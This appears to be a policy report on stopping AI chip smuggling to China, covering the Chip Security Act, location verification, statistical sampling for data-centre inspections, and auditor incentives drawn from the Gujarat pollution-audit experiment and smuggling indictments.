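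The software works with the H100 and H200 but supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. For the older chips, which feature in several of the smuggling cases, the report comes from software on a machine that the operator controls. The limitation seems to come from the product rather than the hardware, since the H100 prototype relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity.

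If NVIDIA had required the software on the servers that OBON allegedly bought in 2024, servers that went straight to China would probably never have reported at all. The missing reports would have been a strong warning, but only if someone had compared the reports received with a list of what OBON had bought. Super Micro sold those servers, so NVIDIA would have needed Super Micro's sales records to notice that some hadn't reported.

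Fleet Intelligence is free, so the burden on honest operators seems modest. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia. He worries that the November licensing rule will slow sales to well-vetted customers, but would gladly adopt the software if it helped those customers get approval.

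### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location verification. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

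The Act had not become law as of 4 December 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package, the last of the leading lawmakers to do so. Congress had not yet released or voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks said that the Act had changed little.

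The most recent detailed text is from June 2026, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it as an addition to the House defence bill. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The text allows several kinds:

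- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- timing tests from a trusted landmark server

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a US cloud provider might only have to certify its own data centres in Malaysia, while a local competitor might have to accept timing tests.

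The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version of the Act, required mechanisms that "implement location verification". The June 2026 text would let operators comply through inventories alone. This suits data centres with no outside connection, but the Act no longer guarantees that anyone will measure how long a chip takes to reply.

The June text sets these deadlines:

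| Time after the Act becomes law | What the Commerce Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose and when to introduce them |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring mechanisms |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Report on whether the mechanisms need improvement |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due at the end of 2027. The first report may also recommend looser export controls for chips that have a mechanism, which would give buyers a reason to cooperate.

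The June text lets the Secretary decide whether the final rule will require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Evidence of tampering would count as a failure. The 2025 draft made it compulsory for licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The June trigger for reporting suits timing tests better, because a slow reply leaves a chip's location unconfirmed but seldom proves that the chip is in the wrong place.

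The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and end user, and require anyone involved in making, selling or shipping the chips to supply this information. That would give BIS the legal basis for a chip registry. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version approved in March would add work for ten full-time employees at BIS and cost the bureau $12 million over 2026–2031.

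None of the Act's requirements would apply to chips in the United States, so the Act alone would not have obliged anyone to check where Hao Global's chips were before they left the country. A firmware update on every chip, wherever NVIDIA sold it, would close this gap. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export powers had not solved the problem. To do so, the Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

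### Objections to the Act

Eastland reports that NVIDIA and other members of an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. The claim of infeasibility is now hard to sustain, because NVIDIA had already acknowledged that its chips could send limited data about their location, according to AI Frontiers, and it now plans to require customers to use software that does so. The objection that tracking is untested has more merit, since the published experiments involved small numbers of GPUs and operators who were not trying to deceive anyone.

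Chip lobbyists also say the requirements would hold back a booming industry. Six companies disagreed in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, described in NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that the Act would make American chip companies more competitive, because buyers and manufacturers could be sure they were complying with the sales restrictions. The direct cost of timing tests is small. A larger commercial risk is that foreign customers who dislike having their chips report to an American company may choose a supplier that doesn't require it.

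The security objection is that answering outside computers gives attackers another way into the chip. The risk depends on the design. Avellar and Grunewald propose a limited interface between the part that answers these computers and the rest of the chip, which would give an attacker fewer ways to attack the rest of the chip. The June text requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when considering later improvements, and to study whether those improvements would introduce new weaknesses.

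NVIDIA has gone further and warned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act explicitly forbids them. That overstates the June text, which contains no outright ban on kill switches. Under that text, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area), a physical change to the hardware for location checks or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity.

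## Inspecting data centres and deciding how many chips to check

Inspectors can examine chips that a timing test cannot reach, such as those still in boxes, and see whether a machine is real. But they cannot examine every chip in a large data centre on every visit, so they have to decide which and how many to check.

### The steps of a visit

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia declares 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator first sends its export licence, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and receiving logs, and names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors compare the list of serial numbers with records that the operator did not write. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what suppliers have shipped over the years, not what is on the site today. Even a rough figure can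 help, because an inspector who knows only that about 10,000 GPUs went to a building will notice if it has room for only 500.

The inspectors then choose the date and the sample, ideally both at random. The operator should commit to its list before it learns the date, and should learn which machines are in the sample only once the inspectors are in the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a similar method at fuel fabrication plants. The plant files its operating data almost as events happen, in "mailbox declarations". Inspectors then arrive at random times and at short notice to compare the data with the material.

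The operator and the inspectors check each other's credentials at the door. The operator needs to know that the visitors are inspectors before showing them around a building full of expensive hardware. The inspectors check their hosts against the names they received earlier. This matters because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

In the server room, the inspectors find each sampled machine, read its serial numbers and look for signs that someone has moved or replaced a label. They also confirm that the machine works, ideally by attestation. The staff should disconnect the server from outside networks during the test, so that a GPU elsewhere cannot respond in its place.

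The inspectors photograph the equipment with a camera that records the time and place, and save copies of the matching inventory records. In their report, they list the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations, and say whether BIS should investigate further. BIS can consult the report when the operator next applies for a licence.

### Why advance notice weakens a visit

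A data centre operator that knows when an inspection will happen can prepare for it. There is evidence of this from financial auditing, where large firms inspect their own teams' work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that the partners in charge could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits the inspectors would choose. Their teams concentrated their effort on those audits.

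Nuclear inspectors worry about borrowing, in which one facility lends material to another for an inspection. The IAEA can respond by inspecting both facilities at about the same time. A borrowed chip would fool an inspector who only counted machines, but borrowing should be easier to catch with chips than with nuclear material, because a borrowed H100 has its own device key and its signature will not match the entry for the missing chip.

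With enough notice, an operator might also bring back the missing chips themselves. A truck can travel between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur in a few hours, but servers in Shenzhen would have to go through customs twice and would probably take days to return. One day's notice would therefore prevent most returns from China, but two weeks' notice would not. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere. It may also conduct some routine inspections without notice.

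Unannounced visits are harder to arrange at data centres that house several customers, each with its own locked cages and access rules. A reasonable compromise might be for inspectors to give a day's notice of the visit without revealing which chips they will check.

### Cameras, guided video and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare on-site visits with three alternatives. The ratings for access and strength are theirs:

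| Method | Main costs | Access required | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Inspectors' time and travel | Invasive | High |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment and installation | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Auditor-directed video | Staff time at both ends | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return requests | A chip registry, shipping and trained staff at receiving offices | Relatively invasive | High |

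A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies and specialist brokers would all find the method difficult to evade. A "medium" rating means that a sophisticated adversary could evade it. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests.

Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The IAEA keeps cameras in tamper-indicating housings at nuclear sites, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. The main new danger is AI-generated video that shows a full server room when the real one is empty. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving each camera a stored cryptographic key that identifies it, and placing it in view of another camera so that any tampering is recorded. Laser scanners could also monitor the space around the racks, so a forger would have to fake two kinds of data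 at once.

Cameras can show that nobody has removed a rack, but not that the machines in it are genuine. They are therefore most useful after inspectors have checked the machines on site.

In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee of the operator carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular rack or read out a serial number. These unpredictable requests make it hard to substitute a recording for live video. The method needs no permanent equipment. The auditor could also ask for attestation during the call. A fake video cannot produce a valid signature, though the signature alone would not prove that it came from the GPU on the screen.

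CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS draw serial numbers at random from a registry and require the owners to mail in those chips for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office through an established carrier. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country. Staff check the chip for tampering and send it back.

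The CNAS scheme would add little to the swaps that data centres already make, because it would call in only about one chip in 2,000. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about nine in every 2,000 (0.45%) a year. However, an operator has to shut down an eight-GPU server to remove one GPU, and BIS might need to lend a replacement.

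The cost per returned chip depends mostly on how many chips are returned. CNAS estimated that a worldwide programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000, or roughly $22,000 and $2,400 per check. Most of the money would pay for staff at 30 offices. Starting only in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would avoid much of that cost. A returned chip is weaker evidence than a visit because it shows that the chip was probably in the right country, but not that it was in the approved building.

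### How many chips to check

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre needs a great many chips to train a frontier model. Simple probability supports this.

Suppose an operator declares N chips, d of them are missing, and an inspector checks n of the N at random. The detection probability is the chance that at least one of the n chips checked is missing.

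The chance that the sample includes any particular chip is n/N, so the chance that it leaves that chip out is 1 − n/N. The chance that it leaves out all d missing chips is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. This gives:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^d

To find the right sample size, the inspector first chooses an acceptable chance of missing the diversion, β. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to β and solving for n gives:

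n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 95% detection probability, β is 0.05. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705, so n ≈ 10,000 × 0.0295 = 295. The same calculation for other shortfalls gives:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 30 |

An inspector can therefore detect a large diversion by checking relatively few chips, but must check almost all of them to detect a single missing chip. If the inspector checks 295 chips and finds them all, the result means that if 100 or more chips had been missing, the inspector would probably have discovered that at least one was missing. It does not mean that the operator is 95% likely to be honest.

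The formula is an approximation because it treats the missing chips as independent of one another. Its error is safe because it leads to more checks than necessary. An exact calculation gives 294 checks for 100 missing chips and 29 for 1,000. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, also found that the approximation overstated the samples needed at a nuclear fuel plant.

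How many chips inspectors need to check depends mainly on the fraction missing, not on the size of the stock. CNAS calculated that 229 checks would give a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million. A 95% chance takes about 300 checks, and almost the same number would be needed if 100 were missing from a stock of 10,000. But if the stock grew to 10 million and inspectors still wanted to detect a loss of 10,000, they would need about ten times as many checks.

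### Significant quantities and timely detection

The IAEA uses the same formula, but it starts with the amount of material that matters and calculates d from that. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, such as 8 kg of plutonium. If a store has 500 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter would need four, so d is 4. For a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, inspectors would check 219 containers.

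In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr describe the IAEA's goal as finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to supply a significant quantity. The agency commonly sets the detection probability at 20%, 50% or 90%, so the 95% in the chip example is stricter than the highest of these. In the plutonium store, a 50% detection probability would require 80 checks and a 20% probability would require 28.

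CNAS used a threshold of 10,000 chips, the number in a large training cluster in 2023. This is harder to justify than the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because 5,000 chips can do half the work of 10,000 and even a few hundred are useful for running models. Any significant quantity for chips would be a policy choice, and BIS would have to revise it as training methods and clusters changed. It would also need to be measured in computing capacity. About 400 B200s have the capacity of 1,000 H100s, so at a site with 10,000 B200s, an inspector would need 75 checks to detect the loss of that capacity, instead of the 30 needed to detect the loss of 1,000 chips.

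The threshold should also apply to a whole country or company, since a diverter could take 100 chips from each of 100 sites. If inspectors made 30 checks at each site, they would have a 26% chance of finding the shortfall at any given site, and would almost certainly find it at one or more of the 100.

*Timely detection* means finding the diversion before the diverter can finish using the material for its purpose. The IAEA estimates that it takes 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months to make them from low-enriched uranium. It therefore plans to check material more often if it can be converted faster.

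A diverted chip needs no conversion and is usable as soon as it is installed. But training a large model may take months, and the diverter benefits more with each month of use. Finding the diversion after two months is therefore still worthwhile if someone can stop the chips from being used or at least stop further shipments. CNAS chose a six-month period, which seems too long to interrupt many training runs but short enough to expose a supplier that keeps diverting chips.

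BIS could begin with imperfect numbers. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that an advisory group gave the IAEA its figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The agency still uses this approach.

### When the formula gives false confidence

The calculation assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection. If an operator says that 2,000 of its 10,000 chips are in boxes that inspectors may not open, and all the missing chips are among those 2,000, checking the other 8,000 will not reveal that any are missing. NVIDIA's partial count at Megaspeed had this weakness. Inspectors should treat a refusal to open the boxes as a failed inspection rather than sample only the remaining chips.

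Checking chips in groups can also lead inspectors to overestimate their chance of detecting a diversion, because smugglers usually take whole servers. Suppose 13 of the 1,250 servers are missing, along with their 104 GPUs. If inspectors choose 37 servers and check all eight GPUs in each, for a total of 296, they have only a 32% chance of including a missing server. To reach 95%, they would have to look for about 257 servers, which they could do quickly by scanning labels.

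Even a perfectly random sample from an operator's list cannot reveal chips left off the list. If the operator received 10,000 chips, sold 100 and declared 9,900, inspectors would find every chip on the list. Comparing the list with the suppliers' shipping records would reveal the gap. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and that the agency later began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

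Finally, the sample may include a decoy that passes the check. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of recognising it. If each check catches a decoy only half the time, the formula becomes:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.5 × n/N)^d

With 100 decoys among 10,000 chips, 295 checks give a 95% chance of detecting at least one decoy if every check is reliable, but only 77% if inspectors miss half the decoys they check. Getting back to 95% takes about 590 checks. If inspectors recognised only one in ten of the decoys they checked, they would need about 2,950. A slow but reliable test such as attestation may therefore cost less overall than a quick look at the label.

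Doubling the sample works only if the inspector has an independent chance of detecting each decoy. But a smuggler is likely to make all the decoys the same way. If the inspector's test cannot recognise that type, every decoy will pass, however many chips are checked. Using two different tests would be better than repeating one.

Honest operators will also fail some checks. At the replacement rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If each were away for a month, about four would be missing at any time, and a sample of 295 would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of including at least one. Inspectors should check repair records before they treat a missing GPU as evidence of diversion.

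### The estimate of 70 inspections a month

Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Each inspection would be a site visit in which inspectors confirm that the number of servers matches expectations and pick a few servers for closer examination.

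Suppose inspectors visit each site at random times and a visit always reveals any missing chips. For a 95% chance of at least one visit in six months, a site needs an average of three visits in that period. Seventy inspections a month, or 420 in six months, would therefore cover 140 sites. A million chips spread over 140 sites is an average of about 7,100 per site.

If the chips were spread over many more sites, inspectors could not visit them all this often. Grunewald's estimate assumes that inspectors visit larger sites more often, which makes sense because most of the chips are there. The 95% is therefore an average over all chips, and the chance of detection would be lower at a small site. Smugglers might respond by using small sites, so inspectors would still need to visit some of them.

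The assumption that a visit reveals the diversion matters more. Inspectors who count the servers and examine a few should notice if many servers are missing, but they would rarely notice a single GPU missing from inside one. If a visit detected the diversion only half the time, 70 inspections a month would give a 78% chance of detection within six months, and inspectors would need 140 a month to restore the chance to 95%.

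CNAS's figure of about 500 checks a year for a million chips is hard to compare with Grunewald's 840 visits because the two schemes have different goals. The CNAS checks are of individual chips and are meant to show only whether smugglers have taken 10,000 or more. Grunewald's visits are meant to make diversion risky for any operator, including one that sells a few hundred chips.

Grunewald estimates that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per visit, which might pay for a local inspector for a day or two but probably not for hundreds of attestation tests by a team from abroad. Grunewald regards the figure as an upper bound because inspectors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only about $25 a year for each $50,000 chip. Finding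 enough inspectors may be harder than paying for them, since 840 visits a year is more than half the number of end-use checks BIS makes for all controlled goods.

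## Choosing, paying and checking auditors

Random samples and surprise visits help only if the inspectors report what they find. If a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to find nothing, because it may lose the client after a bad report and may attract other clients by being lenient. A salesperson who inspects a customer has a similar incentive, since a failed inspection can end the sale.

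### Inspectors with a stake in the sale

NVIDIA and Super Micro often leave customer inspections to their local salespeople, according to GZERO Media. The Taiwanese indictment over 74 smuggled servers describes how this can go wrong. Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary sold the server model only to approved buyers and required a site visit for any order of eight or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The trading firm Flying Tiger Tech ordered 130 and declared it would run them in rented space in Taiwan. When inspectors visited in September 2025, the site lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for that many servers.

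An NVIDIA sales manager allegedly emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, and a Super Micro sales manager had allegedly coached the buyer through the review. A second Super Micro manager allegedly learned where the servers were going and accepted a share of the commissions. If the charges are true, the visit exposed the problem, but the report to headquarters left it out. An inspector who had no stake in the sale and reported directly to compliance staff would probably have stopped the order.

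Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for the NVIDIA manager, whom they call the "core figure", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. NVIDIA replied that its employees have every incentive to work with customers on compliance. Taiwan has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

Having auditors check buyers instead of salespeople may not be enough. In the US case over Super Micro's sales to Southeast Asia, prosecutors allege that Ruei-Tsang Chang, the company's Taiwan manager, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped the buyer control access during audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). KEYT reports an allegation that one auditor was away at entertainment the buyer paid for while the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, supplied photos and videos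 of dummy servers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about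 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
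3. Technical staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

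Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Under the new system, the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%.

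About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average drop is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extreme readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated drop.

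The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new system got the same changes and the sample was too small to test each one alone. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution then jumped under the new system and stayed flat under the old one, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

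The study's design rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the new system depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody repeated the readings, and a lenient auditor would still win more clients without random assignment.

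In 2015 Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### A proposal for accredited export auditors

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Grunewald's export-auditor proposal, which IAPS published in March 2026, would have private firms do more of this work. Chip importers would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would write an audit plan for BIS to approve, carry out random site visits or other checks, and report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

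BIS could impose the audit requirement by making an audit a condition of a licence, or by creating a licence exception that would let an importer that used an approved auditor receive chips without a licence. Both options became more useful in November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

Under the proposal, accounting firms, testing and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms could compete for the work. The proposal's cost estimate is about $2.50 per chip a year at the inspection rate discussed in the previous section. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. Avellar and Grunewald report that no such accreditation system existed as of July 2026.

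The Gujarat result is a warning for this proposal, because importers would choose their own auditors:

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Proposed export audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The importer, from an accredited list |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed price | The importer, at a market price |
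| Main checks on the auditor | Certification and the threat of losing it | Repeat readings, then pay for accuracy | Accreditation, an approved audit plan and penalties for not following it |

The proposal resembles Gujarat's old audit system more than its new one. Certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and BIS accreditation might not do so either unless BIS regularly identified false reports. Grunewald expects competition to produce cheaper methods of detecting diversion, but in Gujarat it pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

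The proposal's safeguards could still make it better than Gujarat's old system. An approved plan can set the number of visits and the tests done on each, which makes skimping easier to prove. A large inspection company that skimped would also risk its reputation and its other business. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation matters more in markets with a few big firms, but note that recent US history suggests it is not enough without oversight.

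The licence exception could worsen the conflict of interest, because a clean audit would spare the importer a licence application and so give it more reason to want a lenient auditor. The conflict could also worsen if BIS accredited manufacturers as auditors, because a company could end up auditing its own customers, the arrangement that allegedly failed in Taiwan. BIS could prevent this by barring any firm that profits from a sale from auditing the buyer.

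### What central assignment would change

BIS could keep most of the proposal and borrow Gujarat's method of matching auditors with clients. Importers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and software would assign each site an auditor from the accredited list. Importers could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

Grunewald's estimate implies 840 visits a year for a million chips. Having a second firm repeat one in five of them would add 168 visits and cost about $500,000, or 50 cents per chip. The repeat visits would have to be unannounced. The Commerce Department's December 2025 inspection of Super Micro's customer in effect repeated the company's own August audit, but the defendants allegedly knew about it in advance. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, surveillance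 cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummy servers for the inspection.

Repeat visits would, however, catch fewer dishonest auditors than they did in Gujarat, because most data centres are probably not diverting chips. Suppose one site in 50 is, and BIS has a second firm recheck a fifth of all visits. An auditor who skipped every visit and reported every site as complete would be wrong about one site in 50, and repeat visits would expose only about one in 250 of the auditor's reports. In Gujarat, about 44% of true readings at plants under the old system were over the limit, so an auditor who reported every reading as compliant would have been caught on about one reading in 11 if a fifth were rechecked.

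BIS would therefore need ways to test auditors at honest sites. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which recommends secretly changing what an inspector should find and checking whether the inspector reports the change. BIS could do this by adding to the auditor's list a few serial numbers of chips that the supplier never shipped to that site. A careful auditor would report these chips as missing, while an auditor who claimed to have found them would have made up the result. BIS would also avoid having to pay auditors for each violation they report, which would encourage false accusations.

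Central assignment also has drawbacks. A new auditor has to learn each site's layout, records and security rules, and operators may not want a series of unfamiliar auditors in their server rooms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A fixed fee would also weaken competition on price, though an auditor that found a cheaper method could keep the savings.

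BIS would have to judge the auditors' work, and its record with its own checks is mixed. In a May review concerning goods bound for Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments for end-use checks, documents the results and completes enforcement actions. In June, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) reported that BIS officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Private auditors could increase the number of checks, but BIS would still have to notice a suspicious report and act on it.

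### Audits of paperwork and compliance programmes

Some audits examine a company's compliance programme (its written procedures, staff training, customer screening and records) rather than hardware. In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee recommended that chip makers audit their own programmes and all their distributors every year.

Carlson and Huneke (2024), in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, doubt that more audits of this kind would reduce diversion. They note that an audit official at one chip company told the subcommittee its distributor audits were "not difficult" and "scripted". They also argue that a small share of distributors probably handles most of the diverted goods, so companies should examine the riskiest ones closely instead of giving all of them the same easy audit.

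Much of the evidence in a paperwork audit comes from the company under audit or its customers. An end-use certificate is the buyer's own statement, and a buyer that plans to divert chips will sign one anyway. According to Nonpro Archive, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as sales to the Southeast Asian buyer grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases for data-centre space. An auditor who reviewed only the files would have seen holds, audits and leases, all apparently in order, but a call to the landlord could have exposed the leases.

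Selling through a respectable distributor can also hide the buyer. Flying Tiger placed its order through Albatron Technology, a distributor listed on the Taiwan stock exchange, and Tom's Hardware reports that Super Micro therefore never examined where Flying Tiger's money came from. An audit of Albatron's procedures might have found nothing wrong, because the auditor would have had to pick individual orders and trace the payments back to the end customer.

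Records from unconnected sources are harder to fake. The New York Times traced nearly 400 Super Micro and Gigabyte servers to Chinese businesses by matching serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with manufacturers' records, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. Both companies could have searched for the same matches. Carlson and Huneke similarly recommend looking for customers whose orders rose soon after export controls cut off another buyer.

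The US government does little to check whether compliance programmes work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* quotes the inspector general's finding that BIS has no programme for assessing the effectiveness of companies' internal processes.

### Access and liability abroad

An auditor needs permission to enter a data centre. The importer can give permission for its own site, but if it sells the servers, the auditor has no contract with the new owner. BIS could allow resale only to buyers who accept the same audits. A dishonest importer would ignore this condition, but it would have to explain to its auditor where the servers had gone.

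Penalties are also harder to enforce abroad. BIS can fine an audit firm that does a lot of business in the United States, but a small foreign firm with no American assets might not pay. BIS could still withdraw the firm's accreditation, but losing it would hurt the firm only if the work was profitable. This is another argument for a fixed fee that comfortably covers the cost of an audit.

Access for auditors is hardest to get in China, where the United States now licenses some H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says end use there is structurally very difficult to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and the line between civilian and military use is blurred. Carlson and Huneke write that Chinese law also makes it risky for Chinese nationals to help enforce other countries'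 rules, even outside China. They note that the US government already considers audits insufficient proof that goods from Xinjiang are free of forced labour, and warn that the Commerce Department may treat export audits in China the same way. Assigning auditors at random would do little to help, because any auditor working in China would depend on local staff who face the same legal risk.

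## Evidence from aid and arms deliveries

The Gujarat experiment tested how to make auditors report honestly. Other researchers have measured how much money or food disappears on its way through intermediaries, and what reduces the loss. Nobody has run comparable experiments on chips, so aid and arms programmes offer some of the best evidence on which safeguards work. The main difference from chip smuggling is that people waiting for food or school funds want the delivery to arrive, whereas a smuggler's customer wants the chips diverted.

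### Certain audits and community monitoring

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent.

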